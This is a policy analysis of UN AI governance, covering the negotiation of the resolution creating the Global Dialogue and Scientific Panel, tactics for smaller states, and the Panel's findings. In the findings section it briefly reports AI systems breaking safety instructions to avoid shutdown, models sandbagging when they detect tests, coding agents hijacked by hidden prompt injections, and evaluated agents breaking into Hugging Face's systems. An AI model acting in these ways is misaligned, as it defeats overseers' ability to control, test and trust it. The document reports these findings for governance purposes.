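| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts and the Assembly elects 40 advisers | A summary by the co-chairs |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A committee of 20, half from a new "Plenary on AI" and half from the Secretary-General | A summary, and a declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
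| Revision 2, 4 June | The Secretary-General recommends 40 experts and the Assembly appoints them | Summaries that feed a chapter on AI in the Compact's review |
| Revision 3, 24 June | The same, with at most two experts per nationality | Summaries, and a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Revision 4, 17 July | The same, with at most two per affiliation | Summaries, and a negotiated declaration |
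| Adopted text, 26 August | The same, with at most two per nationality or affiliation | Summaries, and "common understandings" reached through consultations |

A commentary by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business lobby, preserves the zero draft. ICC (2025) welcomed a dialogue without binding outcomes because governments could then exchange experience without being "drawn into negotiations over wording". CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes the Plenary on AI, a new Assembly body that would have met twice a year. The Plenary appeared only in the first revision and had been dropped three weeks later.

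By early June 2025, the co-facilitators thought they were nearly finished. In their letter of 4 June, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) announced a consultation for 11 June and a silence procedure "shortly thereafter". But the G77 and China said they could not support the draft, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). Adoption took eleven more weeks, and *AI governance cooperation* (2025), a repost of the UN's document list, shows a fifth revision on 1 August.

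The bloc's refusal led to changes in the text. In the 4 June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the Dialogue's agenda item on capacity said only "capacity gaps". Three weeks later, the item mentioned access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* also records new provisions on open-source models and help from UN agencies.

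Paragraph 8, which sets out what the Dialogue should lead to, became weaker in the last weeks of negotiation. The United Nations draft of 17 July provided for "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration". Under the adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will instead hold consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* calls this the most significant change from the fourth revision and says the earlier idea of a separate resolution had been contentious.

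The new wording is less of a defeat than it looks, because the co-chairs must still seek agreement among governments and paragraph 8 does not specify what form that agreement must take. States will argue over this in 2027. Those that want a strong result can push for a written text with commitments, and those that want nothing can say a list of topics would be enough.

From the third revision on, the drafts also explicitly excluded military AI, and the final resolution limits the work of both bodies to "the non-military domain". Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in digital policy, had warned that such a limit could exclude many dual-use systems. The resolution does not define the boundary between military and non-military AI, so a government that wants to discuss AI-assisted attacks on hospitals should present them as a civilian safety problem.

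### What smaller states won and lost

The G77's opening position provides a baseline for judging what developing countries gained in the negotiations, at least as a bloc. In February, the Group of 77 (2025) asked for a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which governments form the plenary and elect the leadership. It wanted the experts to have the power to commission studies and the Dialogue to produce policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks. A month later, the Group of 77 also requested training or fellowships and public information about funding, and asked that no committee select the experts.

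It won several of these points. There is no selection committee, and donations to the Panel and the Dialogue must be public. The adopted text restored, in a shorter form, a phrase giving "due consideration to nominations from Member States" that the July draft had dropped. The Panel's co-chairs answer questions in the Assembly up to twice a year, which at least gives every government a chance to speak to them.

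The bloc's losses were larger than its gains. The Dialogue has no government plenary or separate track for governments, and the Panel may only review existing research. The ICC had asked for this limit on the Panel, which disadvantages poorer states most because few people have studied how AI systems perform in Lao or Tetum. The resolution provides no fellowship programme or new money. The Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York, although the bloc had also wanted it to stay in one place because moving it makes attendance harder for small delegations.

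Losing the funding is harder to defend than losing the plenary of governments, which probably did not hurt smaller states. A plenary could have delayed the Panel's reports or toned them down, as governments sometimes do with the IPCC's summaries. A government with only a few officials working on AI probably gains more from a blunt report than from helping to edit it.

When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the Group of 77 joined the consensus and thanked Kenya, which had negotiated for the bloc for eight months. The group also said that its flexibility did not mean compromise on its core priorities, "first and foremost" capacity-building. Kenya's role is a useful lesson for ASEAN because one well-prepared delegation that attended every meeting had more effect on the text than 130 delegations could have had by attending intermittently.

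### The first Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026, beside the AI for Good summit that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) holds every year. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. The United Nations (2026) reported six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. The programme had four themes:

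- AI's opportunities and implications
- bridging AI divides between and within countries
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights

The meeting had a joint secretariat made up of the Secretary-General's executive office, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The zero draft had named the last three. Their names were cut in June, but this made little difference because all three still served in the secretariat.

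Attendance counts differ. The co-chairs' summary lists more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) counted over 170 countries and 4,200 participants. On either count, the meeting was too large for bargaining. Three-minute speeches from 163 delegations would take more than eight hours, not including time for companies and charities.

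IISD reported that Guterres asked the meeting to concentrate on safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Red lines are uses or abilities of AI that states would ban outright. Civil society groups also wanted the summary to include red lines. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, their list included social scoring, mass biometric surveillance and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

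The co-chairs' summary is their own account of the discussion and does not bind any government. The abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity; gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits; human rights need protection throughout an AI system's life, with particular attention to children; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

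Safety is one of the Dialogue's themes, but unlike capacity and human rights, it has no area of convergence of its own. The abstract mentions risks in general terms but does not cover testing models, reporting incidents, red lines or loss of human control. It again treats "AI safety" in the broad sense, which probably reflects what most delegations wanted to discuss. A government worried about severe harms should assume that the New York session will also leave these topics out unless someone works to include them.

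It remains unconfirmed whether ASEAN spoke as a group in Geneva, or what its members said in their national statements. The UN has put machine-generated transcripts of the sessions online but warns that they are not official records. An adviser who wants to quote a neighbour's position should ask its mission for the written statement.

Before the meeting, the eleven ASEAN members spoke jointly through the G77, which asked the co-chairs for travel support for delegates from developing countries. The resolution encourages donors to provide this support. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, is one of the Scientific Panel's two co-chairs, but she serves in a personal capacity and does not represent the Philippines or ASEAN.

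### Influencing the New York session in May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation. It matters more than the first because, under paragraph 8, its co-chairs will lead the consultations on common understandings. The result will go to the review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that starts in September 2027. In that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

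Suppose Laos, which has a small mission in New York and no AI company, wants the outcome to mention incident reporting so that it would not have to wait 84 days to learn what Australia learned. It could proceed as follows.

Laos could start with the co-chairs, who choose the main topics. The Assembly's President appoints one from a developing country and one from a developed country. Laos could propose a sympathetic ambassador for the role, or visit the co-chairs once they are appointed. Consultations for the Geneva meeting began almost six months ahead, on 13 January 2026, when the Group of 77 (2026) made its first statement. The same lead time for the May 2027 meeting would mean starting in November or early December, so a mission that has heard nothing by the end of 2026 should call the President's office.

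**Delegations can build on wording that states have already accepted.** Laos might want to write that "developers should notify the affected State without delay when an AI system accesses its public systems without authorization." Resolution 78/265, whose drafting the United States led, already encourages the reporting of faults by users and outsiders. Laos could quote that passage first and present its own sentence as an application of it, since some governments will call the sentence a new obligation.

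Laos should prepare a fallback in case the sentence is rejected. Other states might accept "States recognize the value of timely information on AI incidents." This version would create no obligations, but it would add incidents to the list of priority areas and give Laos something to build on in the review. Laos should keep it private until the talks are nearly over, because once it is proposed, nobody will discuss the stronger version.

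One written submission among 1,500 is easy to overlook, so Laos could also bid to co-chair a thematic discussion. For the Geneva meeting, governments and other participants could apply, and the United Nations asked states to put forward a minister or other high-level representative. The extended deadline fell 39 days before the meeting. A similar gap would put the next deadline between late March and late April 2027. A Lao minister who co-chaired the discussion on safe AI could make sure that somebody raised incidents, and speakers' proposals there feed into the co-chairs' summary.

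A small mission should look for partners outside the region. Australia has an obvious reason to support the sentence, and a Latin American or African co-sponsor would make it look less like a regional complaint. Much of this work happens at informal meetings, such as breakfasts. *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (United Nations Foundation, 2026) describes a February 2026 meeting at a foundation's office in New York, where ambassadors, UN officials and companies discussed how to use the new bodies. A small mission should ask for invitations to such meetings, where it can talk briefly with a larger delegation without a script.

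The resolution doesn't specify when the consultations on common understandings will begin, how many rounds there will be, or whether the co-chairs will circulate drafts. If the co-chairs hold a single meeting in August, when many diplomats are on leave, only the large missions will be ready. Several small states could jointly request dates and a first draft by June, which would be a reasonable procedural request and hard to refuse.

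Laos can judge its progress by how the co-chairs describe its proposal on incident reporting. "Some participants suggested" means the proposal is still seen as Laos's own. "Participants emphasized" is better because it indicates wider support. The best result is a sentence in the common understandings that names who should report incidents and to whom. If incidents appear only in a paragraph about "challenges", the attempt has failed for that year.

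### The Assembly's autumn session

The Assembly can also act on civilian AI without the Dialogue. Its six main committees negotiate resolutions every autumn, and AI comes up in the committee on economics and development and the committee on human rights. Another committee deals with weapons. Different diplomats attend each committee, so support for the same wording can vary. A clause on AI and children, for example, will usually get more support in the human rights committee.

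The full Assembly tends to approve the committees' drafts shortly before Christmas. Two of the earlier resolutions that 79/325 recalls, one from 2023 and one from 2024, date from 19 December. A list of the AI texts from autumn 2026 can't be complete until the Assembly has acted on those drafts. An adviser should check the records of both committees before telling a minister what the Assembly has or hasn't adopted. Resolutions on development or digital technology often contain a paragraph on AI without mentioning it in the title, so the adviser should read them in full.

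These paragraphs matter for the Dialogue in May 2027 because its co-chairs can borrow wording on AI incidents or testing that a committee has just agreed on. The co-chairs will probably avoid the subject if the committee has just fought over such wording and given up.

### A new Secretary-General, or an interim one

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and at the start of that month no successor had been chosen. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation. The Council held its tenth informal poll on 30 November, according to People's Daily Online's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor* reports that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 of 15 members in favour, but that two permanent members opposed her and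 every other candidate also faced at least one possible veto.

Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* that the UN Charter has no rule for when the Security Council cannot agree on a Secretary-General. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, has raised the possibility of a caretaker.

The May session does not depend on who becomes the next Secretary-General, because the Assembly ordered it and the Assembly's President appoints the co-chairs. The Secretary-General does decide how many staff the secretariat can spare for the Dialogue "within existing resources", and those resources shrink whenever the UN's budget does. The Secretary-General's executive office is also part of the joint secretariat. If states keep the Panel going, the next Secretary-General will recommend its next forty experts.

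Guterres has also used the office to make AI a higher priority at the UN. He created the advisory body, proposed a global fund and called in Geneva for red lines. A successor who cares mainly about peacekeeping or cutting costs could let all this lapse without breaking any rule. Waltz has said that Washington wants a candidate who can resolve conflicts. A caretaker would probably do even less on AI, since temporary leaders rarely start new projects. Smaller states that liked Guterres's proposals should therefore get them into an Assembly text, so that they don't depend on one person's interest.

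### Whether the Dialogue only produces talk

A year of work led to a Global Dialogue of two days of three-minute speeches and a non-binding summary, which looks like a poor result. Narrower groups have agreed on more. At a meeting France hosted in the summer of 2026, advanced economies made specific commitments on child safety, including joint measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Even supporters of the Dialogue want more from it. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026).

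The best reply from the Global Dialogue's defenders is that it includes countries that other forums leave out. France's invited guests were India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt, none of them from ASEAN. Tammsaar told Kawamori, in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, that the concentration of frontier developers in two countries leaves the others with many questions. Without talks at the UN, most of the 118 countries outside the main initiatives would realistically learn of decisions only after others had made them. In Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, López said that the process was not only for talking and should lead to tangible outcomes.

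Small states have a good precedent for shaping a treaty through the General Assembly. In 1967 Malta had about 300,000 people and no means of mining the seabed. That year its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed in the Assembly that the deep seabed should belong to all humanity. His speech was not binding, but the Assembly set up a committee, adopted a declaration and called a conference, and in 1982 states signed a treaty on the law of the sea that contains his idea.

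But the treaty took another twelve years to enter into force, and the United States never joined. The seabed hardly changed in that time, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. A process that takes 27 years would therefore be useless against severe harms from AI, and one that takes five might be too.

The Dialogue can give a smaller state information, allies and agreed wording at low cost, and nothing else offers that to every country, but it cannot make a developer test a model before release. There are proposals for getting more out of it, such as the staged plan with set priorities in NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), but governments would have to adopt one. If the common understandings of 2027 include a specific task, who will do it and a date for reporting back, critics of the Dialogue will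 have been too harsh. If they only repeat that no country can govern AI alone, smaller states would do better to assign their few diplomats to the Compact's review and the committees.

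## Supplying evidence through the UN scientific panel

Delegates to the Global Dialogue need to know roughly what AI can do before they negotiate over it, and most governments have no staff who can assess this. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give every government the same evidence. Its forty members published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Geneva meeting, and in September they published their first brief on a single incident.

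### What the Panel may cover

The Panel writes one summary report a year and presents it at the Dialogue. It also writes shorter thematic briefs when its members think a subject needs one. It can point out gaps in the research but runs no tests of its own to fill them.

The Assembly limited the Panel to the non-military domain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) therefore excludes autonomous weapons, other military uses, and the military aspects of chemical and biological risks from its preliminary report. The mandate covers a terrorist group asking a chatbot about pathogens, but probably not a state weapons laboratory doing the same.

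The Panel's work must also be relevant to policy without prescribing it. At the launch, a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. According to the UN's automatic transcript, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the restriction makes the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

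The members did not strictly follow this rule. They write that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and that the global AI fund Guterres proposed "may help". A minister who already wants a law or a fund can quote these sentences, but they are weaker evidence than the factual findings around them because the Panel does not compare either idea with the alternatives.

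### Choosing the forty members

Guterres chose his forty nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates first. The members serve until February 2029.

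The panel's forty members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Seventeen are from developing countries in the G77, not counting China, and eight of those are from Africa. This is more informative than the number from outside the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. That number is 36, but it includes members from France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which are wealthy and have strong AI research of their own.

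Two of the Panel's 40 members, Ressa and Leslie Teo, come from ASEAN countries. Teo, from Singapore, is an economist who has worked on SEA-LION, the language model for Southeast Asia. Their 5% share of the Panel is close to ASEAN's share of UN member states but below its share of the world's population, which is over 8%. Nobody on the Panel comes from Indonesia, Vietnam or ASEAN's poorest countries.

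Members' nationalities are only a rough guide to which countries' experience they bring. The Panel lists Hoda Heidari under Iran, but she is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. All members have also promised not to take instructions from any government. The Philippine government can therefore send Ressa research, as anyone can, but should not expect her to defend its positions.

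### The vote on the appointments

The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The two votes against came from the United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's summary of the meeting. She cited sovereignty and said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

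The US objection to regulation does not apply to the Panel, which cannot regulate or even recommend rules. But US opposition could still limit what the Panel can learn about AI models, because developers decide what outsiders may see, many of the most important developers are American, and a government that rejects the Panel has little reason to press them to cooperate. The Panel's two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve despite their government's vote against it.

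Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee. Its representative said the nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the forty names as a single list, so Ukraine could not reject one name without opposing the rest. The summary gives no reasons for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

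### How the members wrote the report

The Panel first met in March 2026. Its members held one three-day meeting in person and over 60 online before the report came out. Ressa said they wrote the text in about a month and a half, using figures through May. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, supported the work with money or in-kind help. UN staff helped with the drafting but answered to the Panel on content.

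The haste led to some errors. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy has the narrower finding that roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. Officials should take figures from the chapters and check the original study before basing a decision on one.

Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on". She explained in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) that the members included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. The report's disclaimer is looser, since under it no member is expected to endorse every point. The members published no dissents, so readers cannot tell which findings some of them doubted.

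### What they found

The report divides its findings into seven domains. The table gives one example from each.

| Domain | Example |
|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions meant to be too hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | In Türkiye, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in maths practice but underperformed in a later assessment |
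| Economy | Young Americans in jobs exposed to AI saw a relative fall in employment of about 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security, systems and environment | Attackers tricked AI coding agents with hidden instructions in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries within a year |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Over 1,000 languages have enough data and speakers online for useful AI but remain unserved |
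| Management and governance | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, and few include a measure of whether they work |

**Capabilities.** The best models correctly answered about 95% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, up from 36% in 2023. The Panel also cites a study which found that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, leading systems would progress from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in 12 to 21 months. The members caution that models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and that some tests are now too easy to show which of the most capable models is better.

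AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see only the results that companies choose to share. Companies also set the danger thresholds above which they restrict a model, and no outside body verifies those thresholds. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so a model could hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on the test.

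The Panel's main example is Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding software flaws. With the help of advanced models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers could use the same ability, so developers gave early access only to selected organisations. Others that used the same software, such as a ministry in Vientiane, had to wait for the patches.

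In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel's members found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions outside the laboratory, and no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous ones.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returned to this subject on 21 September with a brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). About ten weeks earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the brief's press release, Bengio said that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal they did not intend, was capable enough to pursue that goal, and worked in surroundings that did not prevent it from doing so. He said all three conditions had now occurred together in a real system.

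The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an autonomous AI system. Most ASEAN and UN texts avoid this subject, which is AI safety in the narrow sense. People did stop the agents in this case, and the Panel does not predict a severe loss of control. But it refuses to treat that uncertainty as evidence that more capable agents will remain controllable. A smaller state that wants the Dialogue to discuss the subject now has a UN source to cite.

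Access to AI is unequal. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries together have 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

The 75% figure for the American share of AI computing capacity covers only large clusters that researchers know about. The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* wrongly gives it as a share of *global* capacity, and a caption in the report makes nearly the same mistake. The figure is still good evidence that computing capacity is concentrated, but it does not show that a small country should buy its own chips.

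### How the Panel handles uncertainty

The AI panel has no scale like the climate panel's, which attaches fixed probabilities to words such as "likely" (a chance of at least 66%). Its members write that, if current trends continue, AI agents "will soon complete" tasks that take programmers days or weeks. They give no probability, so a finance minister cannot tell whether to plan for a 20% or an 80% chance.

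When studies conflict, the panel's members usually present both results, as they do with studies of young workers in the United States and Denmark. They also report a range of forecasts for economic growth. In the low estimates, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply. The members also mention a survey in which experts disagreed much more about how economies would absorb AI than about how fast it would advance.

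The report also lists subjects on which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, environmental costs and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The members accept that AI is lowering the expertise needed for an attack with biological weapons, but they consider the size of the risk poorly understood.

Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", arguing that forty people who must agree move towards the centre. That is plausible for severe risks, where cautious members can keep out alarming claims. It is less convincing for figures like the 84% attack rate, which is the highest result in the research rather than a typical one.

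### Two other ways to assess the evidence

Governments have used two other models for scientific advice, and the Panel borrows from both.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, belongs to its member governments. Scientists write its long reports, but government delegates approve the summaries line by line, with the scientists present to check that the wording still matches the evidence. A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later in a climate negotiation. But delegates can also remove what embarrasses them. In Berlin in 2014, they cut a summary's charts of emissions by country income group, though the full report kept the data.

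Governments requested the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, and over 100 experts contributed, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The experts had full discretion over the text. The report concentrates on general-purpose AI and its risks, so, unlike the UN report, it does not cover farming or schools.

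| | UN Scientific Panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | The Assembly appoints the experts | They nominate experts and approve the summaries | 29 of them nominate advisers |
| Final say on the text | The forty members | Governments, for the summaries | The experts |
| Speed | Under five months for the preliminary report | Five to seven years for a full cycle | About a year between editions |
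| Main weakness | No government has accepted the findings | Slow, and open to political cuts | Over 160 UN members had no nominee |

The IPCC's procedure would be too slow for AI. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, that length would double at least eight times in five years. A summary could then describe systems that nobody uses any more. The Panel's brief on Hugging Face took about ten weeks, and the UN neither reviewed nor approved it. If the G77 had obtained the government plenary it wanted, the United States could have contested every sentence about an American company.

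This speed comes with weaker acceptance of the Panel's findings. The 117 states that voted for the members did not approve what they would write, so a delegation that dislikes a finding can fairly say it never agreed to it. Copying one or two findings into the common understandings that states will discuss in 2027 would partly solve this. Governments would then have accepted those sentences without spending a week on the whole summary.

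Governments do not edit the International AI Safety Report either, and its narrower subject makes it a better starting point for someone who only needs to know about severe risks. But the two reports are not independent sources, because Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, and the Panel cites that report for some of its main claims, including that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. An official who quotes both may be using the same evidence twice.

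### Criticism of the report

The most detailed criticism concerns the Panel's view of development. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the Panel deplores the power of a few companies while promoting a spread of AI that depends on them. A country could have local firms build its data centres and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. McNeil also considers the Panel's independence unproven and thinks deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is a political choice.

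McNeil is right that investment in local data centres does not by itself give a country control, and the Panel could have explained this better. But its members warn that countries relying on foreign models may lose practical control over standards and safeguards. It is also unfair to blame them for not recommending reforms, since the Assembly told them not to. The Panel does not appear to have answered McNeil directly.

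The co-chairs did answer a different criticism at the launch. An AFP reporter pointed out that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate science without getting governments to act, and asked whether a panel that gives no advice would do any better. Bengio replied that facts become distorted when people mix them with preferences, and he mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. He said that finding agreement on policy is the Dialogue's job. This division of labour makes sense only if the Dialogue produces agreement, and in Geneva it produced no commitments.

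When the Assembly appointed the members, the United Kingdom asked them to publish their rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. The preliminary report gives the number of meetings and states the aim of consensus, but does not describe how the members settled disagreements. Publishing the rules would be easy and would help answer the doubts about the panel's independence.

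### Using one finding in a national decision

Suppose a company offers Timor-Leste's health ministry a chatbot that answers patients' questions in Tetum. The company has good test results in English, and the ministry has no AI specialists. An official could use the Panel's report as follows.

1. **Find the claim and its basis.** The Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. It gives no rate, and the studies it cites date from 2024 and 2025, so they tested older models.
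2. **Check whether it applies.** The report contains nothing on Tetum. Its closest case is Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Tetum has far fewer speakers, so the ministry has no reason to expect better. On the other hand, health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda. The evidence supports testing the chatbot first, but not refusing it outright.
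3. **Set a condition.** The ministry could ask Timorese nurses to put 500 typical questions to the chatbot and mark every dangerous answer. If they find none, the true rate is probably below 0.6%. With 100 questions a day, that could still mean about four dangerous answers a week, so the ministry might let nurses use the chatbot for a year before patients do.
4. **Cite the Panel in the tender.** The company can dismiss one official's worry as ignorance of the technology. That is harder when forty experts whom the General Assembly appointed have written that such systems are not ready for high-stakes use without local testing.

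The official could also make the opposite mistake and quote the finding as proof that this particular chatbot is unsafe. The Panel did not examine the chatbot, and a supplier that had trained its model carefully on Tetum medical texts would have good grounds to dispute that claim.

### The missing evidence from Southeast Asia

The Timorese official has to rely on evidence from Ethiopia and Rwanda because the report has so little from her own region. No ASEAN member appears by name in the findings. The example of an AI-powered scam comes from East Africa, although online scams are one of Southeast Asia's best-known digital problems. A box on open-weight models lists projects from countries including France and South Korea but omits SEA-LION, even though Teo sits on the Panel.

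Some of the evidence exists, but the members did not use it well. They cite two studies to support a passage on eye screening in India, but one of them, by Emma Beede and colleagues (2020), took place in clinics in Thailand. Nurses there often had to photograph patients' eyes in poor light, and the screening system rejected about a fifth of the images. ASEAN health ministries would find that more useful than another benchmark score, but readers of the report would not learn that the study took place in Thailand.

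The panel's members admit that their evidence on jobs comes mainly from rich countries, large firms and formal work. It may not apply to a motorcycle courier in Jakarta or a garment worker in Phnom Penh. The planned briefs on the environment and child safety will have the same weakness if nobody publishes data from the region.

ASEAN governments can do something about this by giving the members research to review. The next annual report will feed into the New York Dialogue in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The first report included figures from as late as about a month before publication, so research from the region should be public by about March. That leaves too little time for new studies but enough to translate existing test results into English and send them to the Panel.

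The panel's members have also said they are ready to take on new tasks that member states set. ASEAN could ask for a thematic brief on AI safety in languages with little training data, and offer Singapore's multilingual tests as a starting point. African states would have good reason to support the request. If Southeast Asia sends its research and the 2027 report still has no findings from the region, ASEAN's missions should ask the co-chairs to explain the omission when the co-chairs next appear before the Assembly.

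## Building the capacity of smaller states to govern AI

Capacity-building means helping a state acquire the staff, institutions, data and computing power it needs to use AI and to govern it. For example, Timor-Leste's health ministry can test a chatbot in Tetum only if somebody there knows how to run the test and has the authority to act on the result. Almost every government at the UN supports capacity-building, partly because the term covers both using and governing AI, so a donor that mainly wants to sell AI can sign the same text as a ministry that mainly wants to check it.

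### What smaller states lack

To check an AI system, a government needs people with the skills to do it, an office that employs them, some computing power, and data in its citizens' languages, and most smaller states are short of all four.

Testing an AI model takes about the same work however many people will use it, so a small country needs about as many testers as a large one. The United Kingdom, with about 69 million people, has over 100 technical staff at its AI Security Institute. Barbados, which co-hosted a UN summit on AI safety in November 2026, has about 280,000 people. At the UK's ratio of staff to population, Barbados would have the equivalent of less than one half-time employee, and Timor-Leste would have two full-time staff.

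Many states also lack an office where the testers could work. In 2024, 59% of UN members had no national AI strategy, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The share was 84% among the least developed countries, a UN category that then included Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste.

The gap in incident response is even wider. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures cited by Gill, the UN's technology envoy, in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The bank classes roughly 25 countries as low-income, so most of them have no team. No ASEAN member is classed as low-income, but a team that deals with computer viruses may be unprepared for an AI agent.

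Computing power gets the most attention, though a regulator probably needs it least, since testers can rent access to most models.

Data in local languages is hard to buy. Leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English but more than 60% of the time in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, according to a Gates Foundation report cited in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system* estimates that 1.2 billion people rely on languages that digital technology serves poorly. Chua and colleagues list a lack of good data sets among the problems Southeast Asian governments share.

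People in Southeast Asia are going online much faster than their governments are hiring. Chua and colleagues report that internet use in the region doubled in a decade to over 73% of the population in 2024. People therefore ask chatbots for medical advice even in countries whose ministries have no AI strategy.

### What the Scientific Panel advises

The UN's Scientific Panel published a brief on capacity-building on 22 November 2026, the day before the Barbados summit. The panel describes three routes to AI capacity: using existing systems, adapting openly available models, and building new ones. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), it found that data is the part a country can reuse most, but that data attracts the least investment. A country can adapt an open language model at modest cost, using rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

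The Panel had already reported that safeguards are weaker in languages with little data. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* says countries can check for this with evaluation sets, which are collections of test questions written with native speakers, with agreed standards for a good answer. A Lao evaluation set would still be useful after the model it first tested was no longer on the market.

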